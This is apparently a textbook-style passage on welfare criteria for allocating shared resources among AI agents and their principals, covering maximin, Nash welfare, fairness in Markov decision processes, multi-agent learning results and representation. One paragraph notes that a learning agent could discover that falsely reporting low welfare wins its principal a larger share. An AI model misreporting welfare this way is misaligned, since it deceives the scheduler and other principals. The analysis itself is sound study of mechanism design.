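Maximising Nash welfare guarantees a limit on envy. An agent envies another if it would rather have the other's bundle. With indivisible goods, some envy may be unavoidable, since two agents who want the only machine can't both have it. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.

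Caragiannis and colleagues proved in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016) that the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is both envy-free up to one good and Pareto efficient when each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the goods in it. The result takes the disagreement point as zero and assumes that some allocation gives every agent something of value. A maximin allocation can fail to be envy-free up to one good, as the four machines show.

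| Criterion | Machines for Amara and Boris | Jobs finished | Both get their maximin share | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 and 4 | 0 and 40 | No | No |
| Nash welfare | 2 and 2 | 2 and 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin and leximin | 3 and 1 | 3 and 10 | No | No |

Under maximin, Boris gets one machine and Amara gets three. Boris would prefer Amara's share to his own even if one of her machines were removed, leaving her with two.

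Maximizing Nash welfare doesn't always give agents as much of their maximin share as it does here. Caragiannis and colleagues show that it guarantees each of n agents at least a fraction 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of their maximin share, and that it can't guarantee a larger fraction in general. This fraction is about 0.62 for two agents, one-half for three and one-quarter for thirteen. Methods designed for maximin shares guarantee more, but maximizing Nash welfare also makes the allocation Pareto efficient without a special procedure.

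Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities, is also easier to approximate than the maximin criterion. In 2018, Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish gave a fast method for finding an allocation whose Nash welfare is within a factor of about 1.45 of the maximum. Their method also produces an allocation that is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good.

These guarantees make Nash welfare a better default than maximin when the agents' principals can't agree on a common scale of welfare. If a reliable scale exists, the earlier objection that Nash welfare ignores differences in need still applies.

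## Uncertain outcomes, repeated decisions and learning agents

So far, the criteria have ranked outcomes that were certain. When outcomes depend on chance, maximin can mean either of two rules, which can rank options differently. Suppose that Amara and Boris both want a machine for one night, and that whoever gets it finishes one job. They could toss a coin for it, or they could share it, but then their programs would slow each other down and each person would finish only 0.3 of a job.

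If maximin compares expected utilities, the coin is better, because each of them expects 0.5 jobs. If it compares results, sharing is better, because one of them is bound to lose the toss and finish nothing. Economists call the first version ex ante and the second ex post:

ex ante maximin: W = minᵢ E[uᵢ]

ex post maximin: W = E[minᵢ uᵢ]

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The coin scores 0.5 on the first formula and 0 on the second, and sharing scores 0.3 on both. Under the utilitarian criterion, the two ways of calculating always give the same score, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expectations.

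The two versions also differ on whether it is better for agents to win and lose together. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a larger machine works, and a working machine serves both agents fully. Each agent expects 0.5 jobs, the same as when they toss a coin for the small machine, so ex ante maximin ranks the two gambles equally. Ex post maximin ranks the larger machine higher, because the expected number of jobs for whichever agent ends up worse off is 0.5 with the larger machine and 0 with the small one.

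### Whether a fair chance is a benefit

Diamond objected to Harsanyi that a fair procedure can itself make a choice better. Ex ante maximin fits Diamond's view, ranking a coin toss above simply handing the machine to Boris because the lowest expected welfare is 0.5 with the toss and 0 without it. Ex post maximin fits Harsanyi's view and ranks the two options equally, since somebody ends up with nothing in both cases.

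Each version of maximin violates one premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Ex ante maximin violates the axioms of expected utility for the group. Ex post maximin satisfies them, but it violates the premise that the group must rank two gambles equally when every member is indifferent between them. It can even conflict with a unanimous preference. Amara and Boris both prefer tossing to sharing, because each expects 0.5 from the toss and 0.3 from sharing, but ex post maximin ranks sharing higher.

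Ex ante maximin has a different problem, because a scheduler that reapplied it after each coin toss would never stop tossing. Once the coin has landed in Boris's favour, Amara's expected utility is 0 and his is 1, and a second toss would raise hers to 0.5. To stop, the scheduler has to treat the first toss as binding or count Amara's lost chance as something she has already received.

The philosopher John Broome defended lotteries by arguing that a chance at a good partly satisfies a person's claim to it. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the loser of a lottery gains nothing from having had a chance, and that if people resent favouritism, their resentment belongs in their utilities. The sum of utilities would then favour tossing a coin, with no change to the theory. But this answer makes the unfairness depend on somebody finding out. If Boris's agent always got the machine and Amara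 never learned of it, there would be no resentment to count, yet she would still seem to have a complaint.

### Decisions over several steps

Agents that share a machine usually do so night after night. The standard model for such repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step, the decision-maker observes the current state and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. The probabilities of the new states depend only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. In the multi-agent version, a joint action consists of one action for each agent, and each agent has its own reward.

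Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, defined four maximin criteria for this model, all for a central decision-maker. Two are the ex ante and ex post versions applied to each agent's total reward. The other two, which they call greedy, apply maximin at every step. The greedy ex post criterion takes the lowest reward at each step and adds these up. The greedy ex ante criterion works backwards from the last step t = H:

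V_t = minᵢ E[Rᵢ + V_(t+1)]

Here Rᵢ is agent i's reward at step t, and V_(t+1) is the group's value from the next step on, which is zero after the last step.

Two nights with the small machine are enough to separate all four.

| Plan for two nights | Ex ante | Ex post | Greedy ex ante | Greedy ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each night | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
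| Toss once for both nights | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share each night | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Taking turns gives each of them one job, but it scores 0 on both greedy criteria. Each night someone has no chance of a job, and V is a single number that doesn't record who. The greedy criteria therefore suit cases where an agent can't wait for its turn. Zhang and Shah give as examples traffic lights, where balancing the flow over an hour may leave one driver waiting a very long time, and wireless networks, whose users care about their current bandwidth. They suggest the ex ante criterion for customers of a computing service, who care about average performance over a period.

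The paper's example for the ex post criterion is an assembly line, whose output depends on its slowest work cell. Maximin is plainly right there because maximizing the slowest cell's output maximizes the factory's output, a reason unrelated to fairness.

Repetition narrows the gap between the ex ante and ex post versions. With a new toss each night, the expected number of jobs for whoever does worse is 0.5 after two nights, below the 0.6 from sharing. After four nights it is 1.25, above the 1.2 from sharing, and after a hundred it is about 46, compared with 30. Someone who cares only about results can therefore accept lotteries for small, frequent decisions and still reject them for large decisions made only once.

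Zhang and Shah also show how to compute each criterion. For the ex ante version, the unknowns are the probabilities that the system is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. Each agent's expected total is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the problem becomes a linear program like the one for dividing resources. Extra constraints ensure that the probability of reaching each state matches the probabilities of the moves that lead there. The resulting policy may have to randomise, as with the coin.

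The greedy criteria take less computation. A program starts at the last step, finds the best action in every state, and works back to the first, so the computation grows linearly with the number of steps. Optimizing the greedy ex post criterion is an ordinary single-agent problem whose reward is the lowest of the agents' rewards.

Zhang and Shah found no exact method for the ex post criterion that stays fast on large problems. They propose using the ex ante solution and checking how far its ex post value could be from the best possible. The solution's ex ante value is an upper limit on the best ex post value, and simulating the policy gives a lower limit. In the two-night example, the first three plans tie on ex ante value, so a solver might return any of them. If it returns taking turns, both limits are 1 and the plan is certainly the best. If it returns the single toss, the limits are 0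 and 1, and the check is uninformative.

They add that randomising may be inappropriate or even unethical in some settings, such as deciding which patients get critical medical equipment. Diamond's argument supports randomising if the patients' claims are equal, because any fixed choice would favour someone without a reason. The warning is more convincing when one patient needs the equipment more and the program randomises only to raise the lowest expected value.

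### Maximin with a small weight on the total

Plain maximin can choose a wasteful policy, just as it ranked schedules R and S equally. In 2014, Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, dealt with this by adding a little of the average:

V = minᵢ uᵢ + (ε/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ)

Here uᵢ is agent i's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and ε is a small positive number. They call the criterion regularised maximin and prove that its best policy is always Pareto efficient. It breaks ties differently from leximin. Leximin ranks (5, 6, 9) above (5, 5, 20) because the second-lowest utility is higher, while regularised maximin ranks (5, 5, 20) above (5, 6, 9) because the total is higher. A larger ε lets a higher total outweigh small losses to the worst-off agent. Even with ε at 0.01, utilities of (4.99, 60, 90) rank above (5, 6, 6).

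The only change to the linear program is to add the new term to the quantity it maximises. But the number of states and joint actions grows exponentially with the number of state variables and agents, so Zhang and Shah also recast the problem as a two-player zero-sum game. The first player picks a deterministic policy, and the second picks an agent. The first player's payoff, which the second tries to minimise, is that agent's utility plus the small term for the average.

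The first player can give the machine to Amara for one night, give it to Boris or make them share it. If the first player always chose Amara, the second would name Boris and the payoff would be 0. The first player does best by choosing Amara or Boris with equal probability, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 whoever the second player names. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best random strategy in this game is the maximin policy.

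The second player's probabilities act as weights on the agents. For given weights, finding the best policy is an ordinary decision problem with a weighted sum as its reward, and fast approximate methods exist for it. The algorithm starts by solving a small game with a few policies and agents. It then searches for a policy that does better against the current weights and an agent that does worse under the current policy. It adds any it finds, solves the game again, and stops when it finds neither.

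Zhang and Shah tested this on a simulated factory line where neighbouring work cells can pass workers or equipment to one another. Each cell's reward was the number of part-finished products it processed. The results for four cells and 20 units of resources were:

| Work cell | Each cell acts for itself | Utilitarian | Regularised maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180.4 | 117.4 | 250.6 |
| 2 | 198.5 | 184.2 | 250.6 |
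| 3 | 216.5 | 290.7 | 250.6 |
| 4 | 234.5 | 444.1 | 250.6 |
| Total | 829.9 | 1,036.4 | 1,002.4 |

Regularised maximin more than doubled the lowest value reached under the utilitarian policy and reduced the total by about 3%. On this factory the linear program took 22 minutes and the game method 35 seconds, though the game method's approximations lowered the slowest cell's value by about 4%. The small loss in the total is weak evidence about other problems, because this factory's output depends on its slowest cell and the sum of the cells' separate throughputs was not a good measure of it.

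### Central and separate control

A central controller can toss one coin and tell both agents the result. If Amara's and Boris's agents each decide independently whether to claim the machine, and a clash wastes the night, the best they can do is each claim it with probability one half. Each then gets it a quarter of the time, so the lowest expected utility falls from 0.5 with the shared coin to 0.25, which is worse than sharing the machine. Zhang and Shah note that one can always derive separate policies from a central one, without loss if the central policy doesn't randomise. If it does, the derived policies may do worse, and the gap between their value and the central policy's limits how much better any other separate policies could be.

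### Training agents on a welfare criterion

These methods assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead, and many learning methods repeatedly adjust a policy in whatever direction seems to raise its score. When the score is a welfare criterion, the adjustment gives each agent's gains the same weight as the criterion does. Under maximin, only the worst-off agent's gains count, so the direction of learning changes abruptly whenever a different agent becomes the worst-off.

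Most of these objectives entered the field between 2019 and 2022. According to Siddique and colleagues, Jiang and Lu had agents learn fairness separately in 2019 while passing information to their neighbours. Other groups then trained neural networks on the generalised Gini criterion, first under one controller and then with separate learners, and Fan and co-authors did the same for Nash welfare.

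Siddique and colleagues show why a fair policy may need to depend on past rewards. Suppose that two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and that the Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other. One action would add (0, 10) and the other (5, 5). The second action scores better on future rewards alone, by 5 to 2. But the totals would be (10, 10) after the first action and (15, 5) after the second, so the first scores better on totals, by 10 to 7. Storing past rewards as part of the state solves this problem. It also stops the endless coin tossing, if the stored record includes chances as well as rewards.

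They trained policies in three simulations, which involved protecting two species, gathering three kinds of resource and advertising seven products. Over five runs, their methods reached higher Gini welfare than methods trained for other goals, as one would expect, since they were trained on that measure. The versions with memory generally did best. In the resource simulation, the version with memory and random choice divided resources less evenly than some rivals but had the highest Gini welfare because it collected more. The "users" in these tests were species, resources and products, so welfare meant a quantity such as the density of sea otters.

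### Results from the Clean Up game

Much of the evidence on separate learners comes from a simulated game called Clean Up. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Waste flows into a river, and apples stop growing when the river is too dirty. Cleaning the river earns no points, so selfish learners rarely do it and all of them end up with few apples.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents with separate neural networks on this game. In the main comparison, all seven had the same goal, either the sum of their expected returns or the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which corresponds to Nash welfare. With the logarithmic goal, the agents collected about 120 apples per episode, shared fairly evenly. With the plain sum, they collected about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest.

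So the agents trained to maximise the total achieved a much lower total. This shows that the sum was a poor training signal here. It is not an argument against the utilitarian criterion, which would also prefer 120 apples to 40. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent had trouble learning which of its own actions helped, because it was rewarded for what others did regardless of what it did itself. Training was short, at 300,000 steps, and they say that newer algorithms might improve the utilitarian result. They also acknowledge that they have not proved that their method converges.

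They varied how much each agent cared about the others as well. With α as the weight on each other agent's logarithm, the most productive group had α at 0.7, and the group with full weight on everyone did worst. They derive how large α must be to make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma:

α = log(T/R) / log(R/S)

T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating alone. With T = 6, R = 4 and S = 1, the threshold is 0.29. Adding 9 to every payoff raises it to 0.55, although each agent still gains the same amount by defecting. As with other uses of logarithms, the designer has to decide what a payoff of zero means.

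*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) gives a more careful comparison. Its agents also learned separately, over 5 million steps. Each had a social preference, such as wanting the others to do well or disliking being ahead of them, added to its own reward or to its learning updates. Some agents saw the others' true rewards. The rest learned a model of their own reward and used it to estimate what they would have earned in another agent's place.

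Mohamed and colleagues tried over a hundred settings at each group size, with three training runs per setting. They picked one setting by total return and one by Nash welfare, then trained each from scratch eight more times. They used Nash welfare only to choose among agents that had finished training, not as a training objective. They computed it as a geometric mean, which equals the average return when all agents earn the same. The ranges below are 95% intervals.

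| Agents | Setting chosen for | Apples | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Total return | 1,010 ± 19 | 62 ± 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Nash welfare | 768 ± 69 | 246 ± 25 | 173 ± 28 |
| 5 | Total return | 1,405 ± 316 | 65 ± 38 | 5 ± 13 |
| 5 | Nash welfare | 1,353 ± 93 | 270 ± 19 | 252 ± 23 |
| 7 | Total return | 2,609 ± 298 | 80 ± 16 | 0 |
| 7 | Nash welfare | 1,953 ± 174 | 199 ± 18 | 34 ± 14 |

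With five agents, the choice of criterion hardly affected the harvest but greatly affected who got it. The two lowest earners did 86% of the cleaning in the group chosen for total return and 51% in the group chosen for Nash welfare; an equal share would be 40%. The intervals for the two harvests overlap almost entirely, so the 52-apple difference could easily be chance, but the difference in Nash welfare could not.

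Equality can reduce the harvest considerably. With three agents and with seven, the group chosen for Nash welfare harvested about a quarter less, and in both cases the intervals don't overlap. Even with five agents, another setting averaged 1,530 apples in the final runs, and its poorest agent got none.

With seven agents, maximin would choose a third setting, in which the agents disliked inequality. They harvested only 1,069 apples, but the poorest agent ended with 116, and Nash welfare was 151. The group chosen for Nash welfare harvested 884 more apples, but its poorest agent ended with 34. This is the same kind of trade-off as between schedules S and Q.

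### Taking turns and choosing leaders

Some burdens can be shared only over time. In Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues used, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, before the others can leave and earn 10 each. The best total is 17, and every episode that reaches it leaves three agents with −1. If the agents took turns, each would average 3.4 per episode. Without a memory of earlier episodes, all the learners that solved the game had the same three agents pull the lever every time.

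Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated past returns, which reduced the weight of its own gains when it had been ahead. One such group averaged a total of 13.1, and its worst-off agent gained 1.3 per episode. Roughly a quarter of the total was lost because, as with the two separate coins, the agents' choices were uncoordinated. Nobody told them whose turn it was, so sometimes too many pulled the lever and sometimes too few.

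Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied games in which one agent leads, the others follow, and leading usually brings a higher return. A mediator, itself a learning program, chooses the leader at each step to raise the lowest expected return among the agents. The agents remain selfish, but the mediator can influence them because it keeps a record of their past rewards and can give fair leaders another turn. That incentive doesn't work on the last step, when no turns remain, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer rewards between agents at the end.

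In Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's version of the game of chicken, a leader who drives straight gets 7 and the follower gets 2, while a leader who brakes gives both 6. Over four rounds, a fixed selfish leader would get 28 and the follower 8. Selfish leaders who alternate would get 18 each, and leaders who always brake would give everyone 24. They report that their mediator reached this best level with two agents and with four, over five training runs. In a prisoner's dilemma, it came close to the best level and did better than fixed leaders, alternation or voting. When they removed the memory and the final threat, leaders switched between fair and selfish actions.

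The followers in these games respond in a fixed way that everyone knows, which makes the mediator's task easier. In the two-agent games, a utilitarian mediator would want the same actions as a maximin mediator, because those actions give a higher total payoff. Braking yields a total of 12 instead of 9, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma yields 3 instead of 1, and the fair choice in a third game, about collecting resources, yields 8 instead of 6. The experiments are evidence that choosing leaders can make selfish agents cooperate, but they do not show whether maximin is the right goal for the mediator.

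### What simulated rewards can't settle

A simulation can show which outcomes a training method reaches and how much total return is lost when the worst-off gain. Judging that 1,353 apples shared evenly are better than 1,405 shared unevenly already requires a welfare criterion. Nash welfare is one such criterion, but using it to score both groups does not justify it.

A high welfare score doesn't show that agents care about one another. In Commons Harvest, a game about not exhausting a supply of apples, Mohamed and colleagues included agents that ignored the others and only rescaled their own rewards. Their group had the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum return of all those tested.

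The rewards also build in a comparison of welfare, because an apple is worth 1 to every agent. An agent that uses its own reward model to judge others' welfare is right only because all the models are alike. In one test, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Under every learning method, those two ate about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the return. The utilitarian criterion would give them more apples because they gain more from each one, while maximin would give them fewer because they are already better off. We couldn't settle which allocation is right by running more training, and the experimenters chose the value of 2 themselves.

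## Whose welfare counts when agents represent others

In the cluster example, each agent's score stood for its principal's welfare. In practice, three numbers can differ: the reward an agent's designer gives it, how fully the agent did what its principal asked, and how good the result is for the principal. A welfare criterion ranks outcomes by whichever of these numbers is used as its input.

### Reward, request and welfare

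Suppose Amara is giving a talk tomorrow morning. Her agent earns one point for each simulation it marks as finished. She has asked it to finish as many as it can, but the talk depends on only two of them, and she didn't think to say which.

Under schedule X, her agent gets many short slots. It marks ten simulations as finished, but six of those stopped at the time limit with incomplete results, and the other four don't include either of the two she needs for the talk. Under schedule Y, it gets one long slot and completes three simulations, including both of those. Boris needs every job he runs, and he finishes five under X and eight under Y.

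| What the utilities measure | X (Amara, Boris) | Y (Amara, Boris) | Utilitarian choice | Nash choice | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of reward | 10, 5 | 3, 8 | X | X | X |
| Requested jobs completed | 4, 5 | 3, 8 | Y | Y | X |
| Results the person needs | 0, 5 | 2, 8 | Y | Y | Y |

The lowest point score in either schedule is Amara's 3 under Y, so maximin selects X, which gives her more points. But X leaves her with nothing to show at her talk, and it is also worse for Boris. If the numbers instead measure how well each schedule meets each person's needs, all three criteria select Y.

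The designer caused the gap between points and completed jobs, but the gap between Amara's request and her needs has other causes. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe two kinds in *The Coasean Singularity?*. People can't state everything they want, just as nobody could rank the whole Netflix catalogue, and an agent may misread what they do state. Both problems grow with the number of things that matter. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of features. A buyer's agent is therefore more likely to report a wrong utility, and under maximin a single wrong number can decide the outcome if it is the lowest. Shahidi and colleagues also want agents to learn when to act alone and when to consult their principals. In Amara's case, asking her one question would have been enough to find out what she needed.

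A request can be bad for the person who makes it even if the agent understands it perfectly. Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences that a person would have with full information and clear thinking. That works for Amara, who would have named the two simulations if she had thought about it. But it also allows an agent to overrule its principal, and her instructions would then no longer restrain an agent that is wrong about her interests. For everyday tasks, it seems safer to act on requests and ask people afterwards whether the results were useful, so that the utilities rest on something the principals have confirmed.

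### Two people against one

Even with accurate utilities, the criteria differ on how much the number of people who want an option should matter. Suppose Amara and Boris want option 1 and Carmen wants option 2. Each person gets utility 1 from their preferred option and 0 from the other, and the group may use a lottery. If option 1 wins with probability p, Amara and Boris each have expected utility p and Carmen has 1 − p.

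The sum of these is 1 + p, so the utilitarian criterion gives option 1 for certain. Maximin raises the smaller of p and 1 − p as far as it can, which gives each option one half. Nash welfare is p × p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is two-thirds. (These are ex ante judgements. Somebody always ends up with 0, so ex post maximin is indifferent between all the lotteries.)

Giving each person an equal say also yields two-thirds. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, call a lottery procedurally fair if each of n people controls 1/n of the probability and puts it on a favourite option. They argue that a good outcome can't replace a say in the decision. For example, two children may both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. If one always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the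 back left, they may be equally satisfied on average, but only one ever gets the front seat.

Nash welfare and an equal say coincide in the lottery because each person values only one option. Caiata and colleagues give a case where they differ. One person values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0.99, and another values them at 0 and 1. Nash welfare chooses option 2 for certain, with utilities of 0.99 and 1. An equal say requires a coin toss, with expected utilities of 0.995 and 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of representation. The loss is large here, since the second person loses 0.5 so that the first can gain 0.005, and the first might well have agreed to give up the coin toss if asked. The case for an equal say is stronger when nobody trusts the utilities, because it only requires knowing each person's favourite.

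The family with parameter a shows how the influence of numbers fades as priority for the worse-off grows. If n people want option 1 and m want option 2, maximising the sum of u^(1−a)/(1−a) sets the odds of option 1 at

p / (1 − p) = (n / m)^(1/a)

Two people against one get odds of 2 to 1 at a = 1 (Nash welfare) and 4 to 1 at a = 1/2 (the square root). A thousand people against one get odds of 1,000 to 1 at a = 1 but only 10 to 1 at a = 3. As a grows without bound, the odds approach 1 to 1 whatever the group sizes, which is the maximin result. This is the clearest objection to maximin for someone who thinks a majority should usually get its way. A defender can answer that a lone person with a different need should not lose every time. Nash welfare addresses both concerns, which makes it the most plausible of the three for repeated decisions like this.

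### Agents that stand for groups

If one agent represents Amara and Boris and another represents Carmen, the designer has to choose whether to apply the criterion to agents or to people.

| Rule | Probability of option 1, counting three people | Probability of option 1, counting two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | Any |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nash welfare | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Equal say | 2/3 | 1/2 |

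Counting agents instead of people takes away the larger group's advantage under every rule except maximin, which never gave it one. Maximin avoids the choice between counting agents and counting people only when everyone in a group fares alike. Suppose one agent acts for a department of ten people and reports their average. Nine of them finish ten jobs each and the tenth finishes none, so the agent reports 9. Another agent acts for one person who finishes six. Maximin over agents helps the person with six jobs, while maximin over people helps the one with none. If a group wants maximin to protect its members, its agent has to report the lowest utility among them, and a system that accepts only one number per agent needs to specify which number to report.

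Political institutions have long faced the same problem. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, asked how much each representative's vote should count on a board whose members represent populations of unequal size. Using a utilitarian criterion, they show that if opinions in different countries are independent, each vote should count in proportion to the expected surplus of support behind it. If 62% of a country's people favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, the surplus is 24% of its population. The rule uses the expected surplus because the board sees only the representative's vote.

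In their example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen is equally likely to favour either of two proposals and gets 1 if the preferred one wins and −1 otherwise. A country of one always has a surplus of 1. If the three citizens of the larger country form their opinions independently, they all agree a quarter of the time, for a surplus of 3, and otherwise split two to one, for a surplus of 1. Its expected surplus is therefore 1.5. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two countries can outvote the third, so the result is the same as one vote per country. With weights proportional to population, the large country decides every vote.

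The next table adds a case in which the three citizens always agree.

| Opinions in the large country | Voting rule | Expected total | Each citizen of a small country | Each citizen of the large country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One vote per country | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Independent | In proportion to population | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always the same | One vote per country | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
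| Always the same | In proportion to population | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The utilitarian criterion selects one vote per country when opinions are independent, and proportional votes when the large country is unanimous. Maximin selects one vote per country in both cases, because proportional votes leave the citizens of the small countries with no influence.

*Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (2007) reports a similar pattern in a more general model. When interests within each constituency are uncorrelated, weights proportional to the square root of population do best by both utilitarian and egalitarian standards. When interests are perfectly correlated, the utilitarian standard requires weights proportional to population and the egalitarian one requires equal weights. The square root appears because independent opinions largely cancel out, so a country with a hundred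 times as many people has an expected surplus only about ten times as large.

Real populations lie between these extremes. Barberà and Jackson model a country as a set of blocks, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree. If every country has the same number of blocks, weights should be proportional to population. If blocks are the same size everywhere, large countries have more of them, and the weights should be close to the square root of population. With blocks of a million people, the second version accounted for 96% of the variation in the voting weights that the Nice Treaty of 2000 gave EU members, compared with 81% for population alone. The draft constitution of 2003 proposed proportional weights instead. Which set of weights gives the higher total welfare therefore depends on how opinions cluster within countries.

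The results carry over to AI agents that vote for groups. An agent for a thousand employees of one firm, who all want the same thing, should have more weight under the utilitarian criterion than an agent for a thousand unconnected customers. The weight also depends on how faithfully the agent represents its group. Barberà and Jackson note that a large country with a dictator whose votes don't track his people's wishes should get less weight than a small country with a responsive representative. This makes good use of votes but is harder to accept as a rule of fairness, because people whose agent serves them badly would also lose influence, and replacing the agent would be a better remedy.

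### Copies and false reports

Software makes it easy to add agents. Suppose Carmen, the only person who wants option 2, registers two extra copies of her agent. Three agents now favour option 2 and two favour option 1. Maximising the sum of utilities switches the choice to option 2, and maximising Nash welfare raises that option's probability from one-third to three-fifths. Maximin still gives each option a probability of one half, because the copies all share one outcome, so they have the same utility and the minimum doesn't change.

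Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, prove this property for a leximin version of the lottery rule. They study a group that divides time or money among several projects, such as a club choosing its meeting times, where each member either likes or dislikes each project. They regard the property as a drawback because someone who has the same tastes as another member can stay at home without affecting the result. They think it makes sense if a club has to offer every member some important training, but that numbers should matter when citizens divide a public budget. A rule based only on preferences treats two people who agree the same as one person with two agents. To give weight to additional people but not to copies, the rule also needs information about whom each agent represents.

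Maximin also has a problem with copies that each claim a separate share. If Amara and Boris divide 100 machine-hours and each hour is worth the same to both, maximin gives them 50 each. If Boris enters four agents, each of the five agents gets 20 hours, and Boris collects 80. The utilitarian criterion leads to the same split if each further hour is worth a little less to an agent than the one before. Briscoe described the same trick for internet connections, and the remedy is also the same, which is to give shares to principals and let each divide a share among as many agents as it likes.

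False reports have different effects under each criterion. Suppose again that Amara and Boris can each finish one job per hour, and that Boris may lie about his rate.

- Under maximin, he should understate it. If he claims that each of his jobs takes three hours, equalising the reported utilities gives him 75 hours and Amara 25.
- Under the utilitarian criterion, he should overstate it. If he claims three jobs per hour, he gets all 100 hours.
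- Nash welfare ignores the rate and gives each of them 50 hours whatever he claims, but he can lie about his disagreement point. If he claims that he could finish 20 jobs elsewhere, he gets 60 hours.

An agent that learns by trial and error to increase its principal's share could discover that reporting low welfare would help, even if nobody instructs it to lie in these ways.

Aziz and colleagues show that people can still have an incentive to look badly off even when they report only likes and dislikes. In their example, member 1 likes projects a and b, member 2 likes only b, and member 3 likes only c. The egalitarian rule gives b and c half the time each, so everyone gets a project they like half the time. If member 1 hides that they like b, no two members seem to like the same project, and the rule gives each project a third of the time. Member 1 then gets a project they like two-thirds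 of the time, while the others' share drops to a third.

The rule can prevent this by excluding people from whatever they claim to dislike. Member 1 would then benefit only from the third of the time spent on a, which is worse for them than telling the truth. Aziz and colleagues prove that no one can gain by lying under the egalitarian rule with such exclusion. A club can keep people out of meetings they said they couldn't attend, and a scheduler can withhold a type of machine that an agent claimed to have no use for, but a city can't keep anyone from hearing a public broadcast.

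Nash welfare gives member 1 the same 2/3 with or without the lie, but in other cases members can gain by lying, even with exclusion. However, it guarantees any group of like-minded people influence in proportion to their number. No rule for this problem can be Pareto efficient, make honesty always the best policy without exclusion, and guarantee each of n members something they like at least 1/n of the time. The paper's third rule gives up efficiency. It assigns each member an equal share of the time and gives that share to whichever of the projects they like has the most support from others. Members never gain by lying, larger groups get more, and the paper's simulations found little inefficiency when there were few members. These properties make the rule attractive for agents whose owners distrust each other.

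### One agent with several principals

A single agent that serves several people avoids some of these problems, but the people may disagree about facts as well as goals. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

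If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell prove that a robot that maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Harsanyi's theorem requires fixed weights, but it assumes that everyone has the same beliefs.

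When beliefs differ, a policy is Pareto efficient only if the weights change as evidence comes in. After an observation o, the weight on principal j becomes proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(o)

where wⱼ is the initial weight and Pⱼ(o) is the probability that j had given to that observation. The robot also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal. With equal initial weights, a red cake leaves weights of 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. With milder disagreement, at 60% against 40%, the scores are 18 and 20, and the robot splits the cake. In a longer task, someone whose predictions keep failing loses priority step by step.

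Whether maximin favors the bet depends on whether it is applied ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, judged by each person's own beliefs, the lowest expected utility is 27, so the bet beats the split. Ex post, the split is better because someone gets nothing under the bet. An observer who judged both people's prospects by the observer's own beliefs would also favor the split. Whatever probability the observer gives to red, the two expected utilities under the bet add up to 30, compared with 40 under the split, and the lower one is at most 15. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they hold conflicting beliefs about the cake, which the economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. Although their agreement is a good reason to let two adults bet on a cake, it gives little reason to let a shared agent stake someone's medical care on whose forecasts come true.

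Critch and Russell hope that countries or companies would rather share a powerful AI system than race to build their own if sharing looks better to each of them. They assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also note that the principals must remain willing to uphold the arrangement once the bets are settled, but the loser of a large bet would have a strong motive to leave.

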